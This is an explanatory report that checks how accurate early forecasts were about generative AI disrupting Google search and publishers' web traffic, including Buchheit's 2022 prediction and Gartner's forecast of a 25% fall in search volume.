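# How accurate were early predictions that generative AI would disrupt web publishing?

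## How search sends readers to websites, and how to check a forecast about it

A search engine returns a page of links to websites that match the words a person types. Google runs the largest one, with about 90% of the world market. Generative AI is software that writes text (or makes images, sound and video) in response to a request. Since late 2022, people have also been able to look things up by asking it a question and reading a few paragraphs of answer, often without opening any website.

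Many publishers had reason to worry about generative AI because they get a large part of their readers from search engines. A publisher here is anyone who runs a website of articles, guides, reviews or reference material, from a newspaper to a one-person blog. Between late 2022 and 2024, investors, analysts, publishers and Google forecast how generative AI would affect search and these websites. Some forecasts included a percentage and a year. To check the forecasts against what had happened by late 2026, we first need to work out what each one predicted, because the forecasters were often talking about different things.

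### From a search to a visit to money

Search engines and publishers have depended on each other for about two decades. As described by the researchers Agarwal and Sen, who study Google's AI answers, publishers write pages and search engines bring them readers by helping people find those pages. A visit that starts with a click on a search results page is called a search referral, and a publisher can earn money from it in several ways.

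Web traffic brings newspapers both advertising money and paid subscriptions, according to Deloitte's *The impact of web traffic on revenues of traditional newspaper publishers*, an older study of France, Germany, Spain and the UK. Publishers charge advertisers by the view, usually quoting a price per thousand views. At the time of the study, newspapers' own sales teams brought in about 65% to 75% of this money, and automated buying brought in the rest. Earnings per thousand views vary a lot. According to Coursera, the online-course company, sites about finance, technology or business tend to earn more than general-interest or entertainment sites, and the visitor's location also matters. So two publishers who lose the same number of visits can lose very different amounts of money.

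Lost search visits can take longer to reduce subscription income, because few visitors ever pay and one who does may have been dropping in from search for months. Review sites have a third source of income, affiliate links to shops, which pay the site a commission if the reader buys something. Android Authority's *Google is now opening Search Labs to the public* (2023), an ordinary news story, has the usual notice at the top that such links "may earn us a commission".

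All of this depends on readers visiting the site, and an AI answer can make the visit unnecessary. Google, for example, now places summaries called AI Overviews above its ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that Google's systems first decide whether a summary would add anything for that particular search. If so, a version of Google's Gemini model works with the ranking system to write one from material on web pages, with links to the sources. A reader who finds enough in the summary stops there, and the publisher whose page supplied the answer earns nothing from that reader. This is called a zero-click search, one that ends without a click to an outside website, though definitions differ between studies. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in the summaries carried display advertising, and that Google's own sponsored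 links still appeared on the same results pages as the summaries.

AI summaries don't necessarily reduce visits to websites, though. When Google launched them, Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *Generative AI in Search* (2024) that people who see them search more, and that a link inside a summary gets more clicks than the same page would get as an ordinary listing. If that holds widely enough, publishers could gain visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, treat the question as open in principle, because a search engine that answers questions could replace visits to its sources or add to them, and only measurement can settle which.

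### The arithmetic

Two lines of multiplication keep the argument straight.

Search referrals = searches × clicks per search × the publisher's share of those clicks

Revenue = visits × revenue per visit + other income

The number of searches, or search volume, counts every search, whether or not the person clicks on anything. Clicks per search falls as zero-click searches become more common. The publisher's share is the fraction of those clicks that go to one particular site. Visits in the second line include search referrals and visits from other sources, such as newsletters, bookmarks, social media, and Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on phones, which publishers count separately from search. Other income is money that doesn't depend on visits, such as a fee from an AI company for the right to use articles.

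Here is an invented gardening website, before and after AI answers arrive. Each visit shows two adverts at $10 per thousand views, so it earns two cents.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Searches on the site's topics | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Clicks per search | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The site's share of clicks | 5% | 5% |
| Search referrals | 30,000 | 22,000 |
| Other visits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
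| Revenue per visit | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Other income | $200 | $200 |
| Revenue | $1,000 | $840 |

People search 10% more than before, but the site still loses 27% of its search referrals and 16% of its revenue. A forecast that people would stop searching would be wrong for this site, even though its owner is worse off. Someone who correctly predicted the 27% loss of search traffic would still be wrong to assume that revenue must fall by the same percentage.

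A site's share of clicks can also change. To get back to 30,000 referrals, the gardening site would need 6.8% of the clicks instead of 5%, and other sites would have to lose the difference. AI summaries may well change how clicks are divided, since nearly 30% of the websites that Xu and colleagues saw cited in them did not appear among the ordinary first-page results for the same search.

Each early forecast concerns a particular part of this arithmetic. The December 2022 forecast that AI would disrupt Google within two years was about the search engine itself. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecast that search volume, the first factor in the first line, would fall 25% by 2026. Other forecasters estimated the second factor, how many clicks AI answers would take from websites. Publishers' forecast that they would lose 20% to 40% of their Google traffic was about the product of all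 three factors. The forecast of $2 billion a year in lost advertising revenue belongs to the second line. The expectation that AI companies would make up the losses is about other visits and other income. Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), Chegg (a homework-help company) and Wikipedia had their own forecasts.

### What launched, and when

Dates matter here, because some forecasters wrote about products that hardly anyone could use yet.

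- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in conversation. The exact day comes from History.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes gave plausible-sounding wrong answers.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) put a chatbot built on an OpenAI model into Bing, its search engine. It cited its sources with links. At first Microsoft ran only a limited preview with a waiting list.
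- May 2023: Google announced the Search Generative Experience (SGE), a test of AI answers in search that people in the US had to sign up for. In Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* the company committed itself to go on "sending valuable traffic to sites across the web". Access opened on 25 May, as Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary (2023), in *3 new ways generative AI can help you search*, announced.
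- 14 May 2024: Google began showing AI answers to everyone in the US, with no sign-up, under the name AI Overviews. It had been trying them on a subset of ordinary users since March, Search Engine Land reported.
- 25 March 2025: AI Overviews reached eight EU countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, and also Switzerland. France was not on the list. Budaraju (2025), in *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*, limited them to signed-in adults.
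- 20 May 2025: Google opened AI Mode to all US users, after a test that began in March according to Google's *A closer look inside AI Mode*. This is a conversational version of search, with more text and fewer links. It breaks a question into subtopics and runs many searches at once, as Reid (2025), in *AI in Search*, explained.

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to give publishers effective control over how its generative AI uses their search content. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) sets out the terms.

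For a year after May 2023, Google showed AI answers only to volunteers and, near the end, to a test group. Any large fall in publishers' traffic during that period must have come mostly from something else.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked if it includes a quantity, a starting point, a date and any conditions attached to it. In May 2024, for example, Reid said that hundreds of millions of people would have AI Overviews that week, and that Google expected the number to pass a billion by the end of the year. Anyone with the user count could check that. Google's 2023 commitment to keep sending "valuable traffic" is much harder to check because it had no amount or date, and it isn't clear what would count as breaking it.

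Some forecasts depend on a condition, which is easy to overlook. For example, a publisher might predict that its traffic will halve if Google shows AI answers to everyone. That forecast can't be judged right or wrong until Google does so.

A forecast also needs to specify which searches it covers. "AI answers cut clicks by half" might refer to all searches or only to those where an AI answer appears. Of the 55,393 trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran in spring 2026, 13.7% brought up an AI Overview; among searches phrased as questions, 64.7% did. If an AI Overview halves clicks wherever it appears, and those searches used to produce as many clicks as any others, total clicks fall by about 7% across the whole sample and by about 32% across the questions.

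A checkable forecast can be right or wrong on four points: the direction of the change, its approximate size, the date by which it happens, and its cause.

It is hard to tell whether AI answers caused a site to lose search traffic, because the loss could also come from a change in Google's rankings, a rival's improvement or the end of an election year. Researchers have two main ways to isolate the effect of AI answers. In a randomised field experiment, they assign real users by chance to different versions of a product, so that differences in behaviour can be attributed to the version. Agarwal and Sen did this with Google's results page. A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could do this for Wikipedia because AI Overviews launched ten months earlier in the United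 States than in Europe.

The size of a predicted change also needs a benchmark, and the simplest is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the quantity will stay as it is. A forecaster who can't beat it has added nothing, even if the direction was right. The gardening site's search referrals fell from 30,000 to 22,000, so the no-change forecast missed by 8,000. A forecast of 15,000 would have missed by 7,000 and narrowly beaten it, while a forecast of 12,000 would have missed by 10,000 and lost. In general, a forecast of a fall beats no change only if the actual fall is more than half the predicted one. The no-change forecast is an easy benchmark to beat, and if a quantity was already growing or shrinking before the forecast, extending the trend would be a harder test.

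### Where the numbers come from

No single source of data covers the chain from search to revenue, and each kind misses something different.

Companies such as Google have the most complete records, choose what to publish from them, and sometimes explain their method. Reid said in 2025 that AI Overviews had raised Google use by over 10% in its biggest markets, for the kinds of search that show them. A footnote explained that Google had compared people who saw the summaries with people who didn't. That method is sound, but it doesn't measure clicks to websites. Figures for clicks have been vaguer. In July 2026 Google's Nick Fox said that AI features in search sent billions of clicks to websites every week. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, pointed out that outsiders can't check this number. A week later Southern (2026), in *Google's Q2*, compared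 such round totals with the precise revenue figures that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just reported. Even a correct total wouldn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI.

A browsing panel is a group of people who let a company or researcher record their web activity, which is used to estimate what everyone does. Panels can show what people do after a search, on any site, without Google's help. Agarwal and Sen recorded over 1,000 people for two weeks through a Chrome extension. But volunteers may not be typical, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suspect that these were more active and knowledgeable than most users. A desktop browser extension also misses what people do in phone apps, and a thousand people make too few visits to say much about any one small site. Commercial firms publish estimates from far larger datasets. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google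 AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data in October 2026, which may differ from its share of all searches.

Publishers have exact counts of their own visits. Google's free Search Console also shows them how often their links appeared in search and how often people clicked on them. It lists at most 1,000 top queries and leaves out rare ones to protect privacy, according to Google's *Performance report (Search results)*. When AI Overviews launched in the US, Google's John Mueller said that Search Console would not report them separately, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The first separate reports arrived in June 2026 for a subset of sites, and they counted appearances but not clicks (Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026)). Clicks began to appear on 1 December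 2026, two and a half years after the launch (Schwartz (2026), *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

Google announced on the same day that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. This rate is clicks divided by the number of times a link appeared, not clicks per search. The newsletter writer Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found that the claim did not hold for most of the sites he examined, though he said they weren't a fair sample. He also noted that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. Publishers' own records generally have the same weakness, because an owner who sees referrals fall can't tell whether people searched less, clicked less or clicked on other sites. Wikipedia publishes unusually detailed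 records, but even there Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had no data on readers' countries, could not separate the search engines, and lacked monthly counts below ten.

Keyword tools repeatedly run a list of searches and record which sites appear, in what position, and whether there is an AI answer on top. They can follow thousands of searches for months and cover competitors' sites as easily as the client's. However, the results depend heavily on which searches are on the list, as the gap between 13.7% and 64.7% in the work by Xu and colleagues shows. Xu and colleagues ran their searches from one place in the US, each time in a fresh browser with no history. This keeps earlier searches from affecting the results, but most people don't use Google that way. Keyword tools also don't observe real searchers, so any click figures they give are estimates from some other source.

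## The December 2022 forecast that AI would disrupt Google within two years

On 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Buchheit, the former Google engineer who created Gmail, wrote in a Twitter thread that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". Hearing (2023) reported on the thread two months later in the *Fortune* article *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*.

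### A date, a mechanism and a dilemma

Buchheit made three claims that can be judged separately. He predicted that AI would disrupt Google within a year or two, which set a deadline of 1 December 2024. He expected AI to do this by eliminating the search results page, where Google makes most of its money. He also thought that even if Google caught up in AI, it couldn't "fully deploy" the technology without destroying its most valuable business.

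Buchheit predicted that the browser's address bar would become an AI that completes a person's question as they type and gives the best answer, which might be a link to a website or a product. In the background, the AI would use the old search engine to collect information and links, then summarise them. He compared this to asking a professional researcher who works instantly. He did not insist that the product would be ChatGPT.

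The dilemma arises because advertisers usually pay Google when somebody clicks on an advert beside its search results. A person who already has a complete answer has less reason to click on anything, so better answers could mean fewer paid clicks. A newcomer with no advertising business wouldn't have this problem.

Buchheit put no number on "total disruption", but a comparison he made elsewhere in the thread suggests a standard. TechNewsWorld's *Gmail Creator Predicts AI Will Totally Disrupt Google Search* quotes him recalling that the Yellow Pages, the printed directories of businesses, were a great business until Google got so good that everyone stopped using them. He wrote that AI would do the same to web search. By that standard, most people would have to stop searching on Google, or Google would have to lose most of what it earns from their searches.

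He also wrote "may", which headline writers at both publications turned into a flat prediction. A forecast that something may happen can never be strictly wrong, but he wrote without hedging that AI "will" eliminate the results page.

### The code red and the hopes for Bing

More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days, according to *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week* (Mollman, 2022). When Mollman's son asked for Bakugan, Mollman didn't know what it was. Google showed adverts for it and questions that made sense only to people who already knew. ChatGPT explained in a paragraph that it was an animated television series with a line of toys. Mollman thought answers like this could reduce the use of search engines, although ChatGPT couldn't look anything up on the internet.

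Later that December, journalists reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat. By February, Google had more than 20 AI projects under way, and Microsoft had made a deal with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing. Hearing took these events as signs that the prediction was already starting to come true. They were good evidence that Google's managers were worried, but very little evidence of whether people were leaving Google. Hearing gave no figures for that.

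Bing seemed well placed to benefit, because Microsoft had far less search advertising to lose. Ben Kobren of Neeva, a small AI search engine competing with Google, told TechNewsWorld that users would now start moving to alternatives in significant numbers for the first time. He said nobody could predict how big the shift would be in two years.

### What the doubters argued

The AI researcher Andrew Ng described the technical obstacles in *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, a letter he sent to his readers soon after the code red. He explained that a chatbot that answers from memory can store only a limited amount of information. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, needed about 350 gigabytes to store its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. That is more than Wikipedia's 150 gigabytes, but some estimates put the whole internet at 5 billion gigabytes. Search engines can point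 to pages anywhere on the internet, so they can answer many questions that a model with a fixed memory can't.

Ng saw a way round this in retrieval-augmented generation, where the system first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Ng expected this approach, which Buchheit had also described, to be complex to run at scale. He shared Buchheit's doubt about money, asking where the adverts would go if Google delivered text. But he also listed Google's defences. It controls the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, which steer people to its search engine. Its advertising system earns more from each user's attention than its competitors' systems do, so it can afford to pay other browser makers to make Google the default.

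TechNewsWorld quoted several other analysts who were more doubtful. Rowan Curran of Forrester, a market research company, pointed out that people often don't want a single answer. Someone looking for a restaurant may prefer a list with ratings. He also thought it would be too expensive to keep retraining a model on everything new on the internet. Ross Rubin of Reticle Research argued that Google could keep its lead by being the default in browsers and phones, even if somebody else built a better product. Greg Sterling of Near Media, a news and analysis website, made the best argument, which was that if every search engine added AI answers, "including Google", the change might not be very disruptive.

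Curran's point about retraining applied to a system that Buchheit hadn't proposed. A model doesn't need retraining for each new page if it reads current web pages when someone asks a question, as Google's AI Overviews do.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive was sceptical that AI would disrupt Google in *Everybody Calm Down. ChatGPT Didn't Kill Google* (2023), published the day after Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot. It argued that Google was in a unique position to bring what OpenAI had started to the masses, because its traffic gave it a constant supply of user feedback for improving its results. The agency also guessed that the results page might come to look more like a conversation with cited sources.

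### Google's position when the two years ran out

Alphabet reported that Google took in $54.03 billion from "Search and other" in the fourth quarter of 2024, when Buchheit's two years ended. This category covers advertising on Google's search pages and on some of its other services, such as Gmail and Maps. Paid clicks, which are clicks on those adverts, were 5% higher in 2024 than in 2023, according to Alphabet's annual report. Google still showed a results page, with an AI summary above it for some searches. Because ad clicks rose, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than Buchheit's.

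Bing did not displace Google either, although it had AI answers for more than a year before Google showed them to everyone in the US. Google still has about 90% of the world search market, which suggests that AI answers alone are not enough to pull many people away from a search engine.

Bing grew 20% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 14.5% for Google Search, Barchart reported, but from a much smaller base. At those rates, a rival a tenth of Google's size would take about 49 years to catch up.

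Market share compares search engines with one another, so it doesn't include questions that people take to ChatGPT instead. The podcast host Alex Kantrowitz, whom Mollman quoted in December 2022, didn't expect chatbots to replace search but thought that losing even 5% of its market share would be a huge loss for Google. Google reports that people are making more searches overall, which could hide such a loss. Gartner's forecast can be used to test for it.

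### The dilemma arrives late, and in part

For most of the next two years, AI answers did not appear to hurt Google's income. In October 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Overviews earned about as much as ordinary search, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, reported that Search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025 (*Q4 earnings call*), 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second (*Q2 2026 earnings call*).

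Growth in Search and other revenue then slowed to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue was $63.35 billion, almost the same as the $63.3 billion PPC Land had reported for the previous quarter. Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years, so Google was earning less from the average search.

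Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports figures from Alphabet's filing to US regulators. Paid clicks rose 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, and the average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. The quarter's increases in clicks and price together account for its 12% growth in revenue, so the slowdown came from the number of clicks. People still clicked on more adverts than a year earlier, which Buchheit's forecast would not lead anyone to expect.

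Google gave AI Mode as a reason for the slower growth. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) reprints remarks from The Register in which Schindler said that searches there brought in less money. Southern's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026) treats this as one reason among several. But Schindler also said that people would not otherwise have made most of their AI Mode searches, and that these searches would create more chances to earn money over time. On the same day, Google extended adverts in AI Mode from the US to the rest of the world.

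Whether AI Mode is costing Google money depends on how much its searches earn and how many of them replace ordinary searches. Suppose an ordinary search earns one unit of revenue, an AI Mode search earns *m* units, and a share *r* of AI Mode searches replace ordinary ones. Each AI Mode search then changes Google's revenue by *m* − *r* on average. If *r* is 40% and an AI Mode search earns half as much as an ordinary one, Google gains 0.1 units per AI Mode search. If it earns a fifth as much, Google loses 0.2. Schindler's "majority" means that *r* is below one half, but "lower" could describe either value of *m*.

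This is close to the dilemma Buchheit described, and his word "fully" matters. AI Overviews leave the ordinary results and adverts on the page, and these pages earned about the same as before. AI Mode replaces much more of the page and earns less. If Google moves everyone to something like AI Mode, the problem could grow. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, argued that the two AI features and traditional search are already becoming one product. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, judged that AI Mode was growing faster than its earnings, and that all but one of the causes Google gave for the slowdown were temporary.

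Some of the reaction went further than the figures justified. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, cited New York Times reporting that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. The share fell mostly because Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, to $30.71 billion. If cloud revenue had stayed the same, search would have made up about 57% of the total. Landymore also quoted a marketer, Marshall Evans, who had cut one client's spending on search adverts from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to streaming platforms and Reddit. Other advertisers may be doing the same, but not yet enough to stop paid clicks from rising.

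Alphabet's shares also fell by about 10% after the results. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) links the drop to AI Mode, but investors also had reason to sell because profit was $2.12 a share, below the roughly $3.01 expected. Xinhua attributed most of the fall in profit to losses on shares that Alphabet holds in other companies.

### Seer's review, and the verdict

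In June 2026, Seer Interactive reviewed the accuracy of its 2023 post. The author credited the post with correctly predicting that Google would survive, since it was still the top search engine, but said the post had underestimated how quickly the results page would change and how soon AI answers would become the main experience instead of an add-on. The author also regretted framing the question as whether ChatGPT would kill Google, because many people now use both.

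In its review, Seer replaced the old text with the new, so readers of the page can't compare the grade with the original wording. "Main experience" is also too strong for search as a whole, because AI Mode still accounted for under a tenth of the searches in Similarweb's data, and most of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran brought up no AI Overview.

Seer graded Buchheit too. It thought he wasn't far off but had got the timeline and the mechanism wrong, because it was Google, not ChatGPT, that changed the results page. This seems unfair on the mechanism, since Buchheit had said that the AI would use the old search engine to gather information and links and then summarise them, which is a good description of an AI Overview. He was wrong about who would do it, because he thought Google's advertising would hold it back. Google introduced AI Overviews 17 months after his thread,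 well within his two years.

On the four tests, Buchheit's forecast was wrong about the direction of Google's business, and "total" and "eliminate" were far too strong. The disruption did not come within two years, though Google's first general release of AI answers did. He was right that AI would change the results page, and partly right that a fuller version would earn Google less. The lower earnings from AI Mode appeared almost four years after he wrote, when Google's search revenue was still growing by 12% a year.

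## Gartner's forecast of a 25% fall in search volume by 2026

Buchheit wrote about Google's business, which can do well even while people take some of their questions elsewhere. Gartner, the research and advisory firm, made a forecast about search volume. Its press release of 19 February 2024 began, "By 2026, traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" (Gartner, 2024). The firm expected search marketing to lose market share to "AI chatbots and other virtual agents". Alan Antin, the analyst who made the forecast, said generative AI tools were becoming "substitute answer engines" for questions that people might once have typed into a search engine.

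### Gaps in the wording

The forecast has a quantity, a percentage and a date, so it looks easy to check, but Gartner didn't fully define any of them.

Gartner did not name the search engines its forecast covered. This omission matters least, because Google has about 90% of the market and any large fall would have to happen there. Gartner also did not give a starting point, such as the number of searches in 2023, or specify whether it meant the whole world or only the US. "By 2026" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, a difference of twelve months in a forecast with two or three years to run.

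The biggest gap in Gartner's forecast is that it leaves unclear whether a Google search that brings up an AI summary counts as a traditional search. Google had been testing these summaries on volunteers for nine months when the forecast was published. If such searches count, volume can fall only if people search less, but if they don't, Google alone could make the forecast come true by redesigning its results page.

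Gartner also wrote about volume and market share in the same sentence, although the two can move in opposite directions. If people search 10% more but their use of chatbots doubles, search engines lose share while their volume grows.

### "Just through internal debate"

A few weeks later, the journalist Kantrowitz asked Antin how Gartner had arrived at 25%, in *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* "Just through internal debate," Antin said. He added that the first number somebody suggested had been higher.

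Antin began with ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any earlier product. He accepted that its growth had since levelled off. He also accepted that 100 million users were too few to cause a 25% fall, because people made over 8 billion searches a day, according to an outside estimate that Gartner had not checked. A quarter of that is 2 billion, so each ChatGPT user would have had to give up about 20 searches a day.

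So the forecast depended on something bigger than ChatGPT, and Antin gave Apple as an example. If Apple built an AI answer tool into the iPhone, the owners of over 1.5 billion phones would have it without downloading or subscribing to anything, and each would need to replace only one or two searches a day. Kantrowitz objected that Google was paying Apple $18 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine. Antin replied that change might come slowly, through new products, or quickly, if a company decided to end such an arrangement.

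Gartner's analysts then put rough probabilities on such events happening within a couple of years. Antin called the result "not tremendously scientific". He didn't give the probabilities, but as an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that little changes and an even chance that Apple's decision halves the number of searches. The average is a fall of 25%, though neither outcome is close to that. The press release said the fall "will" happen, so its readers would not have guessed that the forecast depended on an event that might never occur.

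The estimate of 8 billion searches a day was also too low. Google handled about 5 trillion searches in 2024, or almost 14 billion a day. SparkToro's *New Research* uses the same annual figure. At that volume, chatbots would have had to replace about 3.4 billion searches a day to cause a 25% fall.

Antin was more careful in conversation than in the press release. He said Gartner would probably update the number the following year, because so much was changing.

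### The objections, and a poll

Kantrowitz told Antin that the number had struck him as crazy. In his experience, a strong competitor slows an internet company's growth but doesn't shrink the company by a quarter in two years. Bing had also gained hardly any share in 2023 despite its chatbot. He suspected that people used search engines mainly to get to websites and chatbots to satisfy their curiosity, so the two overlapped little.

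The trade site Search Engine Journal listed seven objections, several of which now look weak. One was that generative AI was too unreliable to be ready for wide use in two years, but Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua. Another was that an AI answer was then about ten times as expensive as an ordinary search, but Google introduced AI Overviews for every US user a few months later. The site also cited a Gartner survey in which only 8% of customers had used a chatbot the last time they needed customer service, but the use of companies' help-desk chatbots is a poor guide to how readily people would adopt ChatGPT.

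A stronger objection to the forecast was that AI search engines such as Perplexity still need an ordinary search index to find pages, so in a sense traditional search carries on behind the chatbot. This wouldn't have refuted the forecast, though, because Antin told Kantrowitz that using Perplexity did count as replacing traditional search. The objection that lasted was that Gartner had assumed search engines would stay the same. Google added its own AI answers, so people could get them without leaving Google.

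Datos, which records the browsing of a very large panel of desktop users, checked the forecast against its 2023 data in *Predicted 25% Drop In Search Volume Remains Unclear*. Google's share of visits to four sites (Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI) slipped from 91.5% to 90.7% over the year. OpenAI's share peaked at 3.1% in the spring and then settled between 1.1% and 1.4%, as many people tried its tools and then used them much less. Datos concluded that 2026 was too soon for AI to challenge Google seriously. It was right about Google, but the loss of interest in chatbots didn't last. In 2025, between 25% and 37% of US desktop users on its panel used ChatGPT.

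People who worked in search were less sceptical. Two days after the forecast, a poll on X asked search engine optimisers, who help websites to rank higher, how search volume would change by 2026. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to fall by 25% or more, and under 20% expected no change, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024). Anyone could answer, so the percentages don't represent the profession, but Gartner's forecast clearly wasn't unusual among people whose income depended on search.

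### Google's own count

Only Google can count every search made on Google. In the third quarter of 2025, its executives reported that total searches were up on the year before and growing faster than in the previous quarter, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. They said the same of commercial searches, which are made by people who may be about to buy something. A year later, Pichai said growth was at its fastest in five years. If both statements are right, people made more searches in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024, so search volume did not fall 25% between those dates.

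Pichai's claim that Google searches grew is probably true, since executives who mislead investors on an earnings call can end up in court. The size of the growth is unknown. Abu-Fadel (2026) pointed out in *Google Search query growth hits five-year high* that Pichai gave no growth rate or total and did not separate AI features from ordinary search.

It also isn't clear what Google counts as one search. People can ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, and Goodwin reports that the average number of prompts per session more than doubled between January 2026 and the autumn. If Google counts each prompt, its total can rise because people ask more questions per session, even if they don't use Google more often.

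### Searches per person on desktop computers

Datos publishes a quarterly report with Rand Fishkin, head of the audience research company SparkToro. In the report for the end of 2025, the figure that seemed to support Gartner most was a fall of nearly 20% in a year in Google searches per US searcher, though the fall was only 2–3% in the EU and UK, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Fishkin suspected that AI answers were responsible, because people who get an answer straight away don't need a second or third search. Even if he was right, he meant Google's own AI answers, whereas Gartner had blamed chatbots.

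Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025*, a write-up of the webinar about the report, puts the fall at 15%, from 120.74 searches per average US searcher in October 2024 to 103 in October 2025. It attributes the high starting point to the 2024 presidential election, when some groups searched far more than usual, and treats about 100 searches a month as normal.

The small change in Europe fits the election explanation, but it also fits Fishkin's, since Google introduced AI Overviews there later. The US figures for the next few months are more helpful. The average dropped to 95.3 in December 2025 but was back at 102.5 in March 2026, according to a second PPC Land report (2026). Google was pushing AI Mode harder by then, so if AI answers were steadily reducing searches, the average should have kept falling. Fishkin called the average "the canary in the coalmine" and took its recovery as a sign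 that AI wasn't pulling people away from Google.

Search's share of desktop activity has also changed little. Traditional search engines accounted for 10.36% of US desktop activity at the end of 2024 and 10.21% a year later. In the second quarter of 2026 they accounted for 10.52% of page visits, according to EMARKETER's *Google is keeping more search traffic in its own ecosystem*.

The share of US desktop Google searches made to find information rose from 55.52% to 64.55% in the year to early 2026, while the share aimed at reaching a particular website fell. This shift doesn't fit well with Gartner's expectation that chatbots would take questions away from search engines, or with Kantrowitz's idea that people use search engines mainly to get to websites.

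Datos doesn't track phones, where people make about two-thirds of their searches. The average number of searches per person also doesn't show whether total searches rose or fell, because the number of people searching can change.

### The 29% that wasn't a fall

In July 2026, the marketing agency Fractl announced that search had already fallen 29% by April 2026, passing the 25% Gartner had forecast. Fractl and Search Engine Land had examined 1,010,848 search terms in eight industries, each with at least 10,000 searches a month, using estimates from Semrush, a keyword tool company that also owns Datos. PPC Land repeated Fractl's claim before explaining that overall demand was flat.

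The 29% is the share of monthly searches that were for declining terms, not the amount by which searches fell. Fractl sorted the terms by whether their volume had dropped by more than 15% in a year, grown by more than 15%, or done neither. The declining terms accounted for 10.29 billion of the 35.4 billion monthly searches. If a term with 10,000 searches had lost a fifth of its volume, all 10,000 counted toward the 10.29 billion.

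Fractl also reported that growing terms accounted for 10.31 billion searches, and concluded that the net change was close to zero, at plus 16.8 million a month. This figure has the same problem, because it appears to be one group's volume subtracted from the other's. If one term fell from 150 searches to 100 and another rose from 80 to 100, the two groups would have equal volume and this method would give a net change of zero, although total searches had dropped from 230 to 200. The study therefore doesn't show whether total demand rose, fell or stayed the same.

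It is more useful for showing which searches are declining. Declining terms made up 37.7% of search volume in financial technology and 15.2% in lifestyle. The share was higher for terms that compare products (36%) than for general informational ones (19%), perhaps because a chatbot can compare two cars or two software packages and recommend one.

Fixed lists of popular terms can also mislead because people are changing how they phrase searches. Faulkner (2026), in *Why Your Top Keywords Are Quietly Losing Volume*, analysed 1.35 million UK search terms and found that the most common ones were declining in seven of nine categories while longer, rarer ones grew. Datos also found growth in US searches of six to nine words. If someone who used to type "running shoes" now types "best running shoes for flat feet", the count for the popular term falls even though Google's total is unchanged.

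### Chatbots next to search engines

Gartner expected search volume to fall because people would use AI tools in place of search engines. On desktop computers, AI tools' share of US page visits rose from 1.31% in early 2025 to only 1.83% in the second quarter of 2026, when search engines still received almost six visits for each visit to an AI tool.

SparkToro tried to count searches instead of visits, using Datos' records for 41 large websites at the end of 2025. About 80% of US desktop searches took place on traditional search engines, 10% on shopping and travel sites, 5.5% on social networks and 3.2% on AI tools. SparkToro counted each chatbot conversation as one search, including conversations about programming or pictures that had nothing to do with searching. Google's share fell by 3.5 percentage points during 2025, but ChatGPT's share also fell, while Amazon, Bing and YouTube gained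 share.

A study by Ethan Smith of the marketing company Graphite counted 45 billion AI sessions a month worldwide, equal to 56% of search engine use, or 34% in the US. Much of the growth was in phone apps, according to Search Engine Land's *AI assistants now equal 56% of global search engine volume*. The site took the study as evidence that AI was not shrinking demand for search, because combined use of AI and search engines had grown 26% since 2023.

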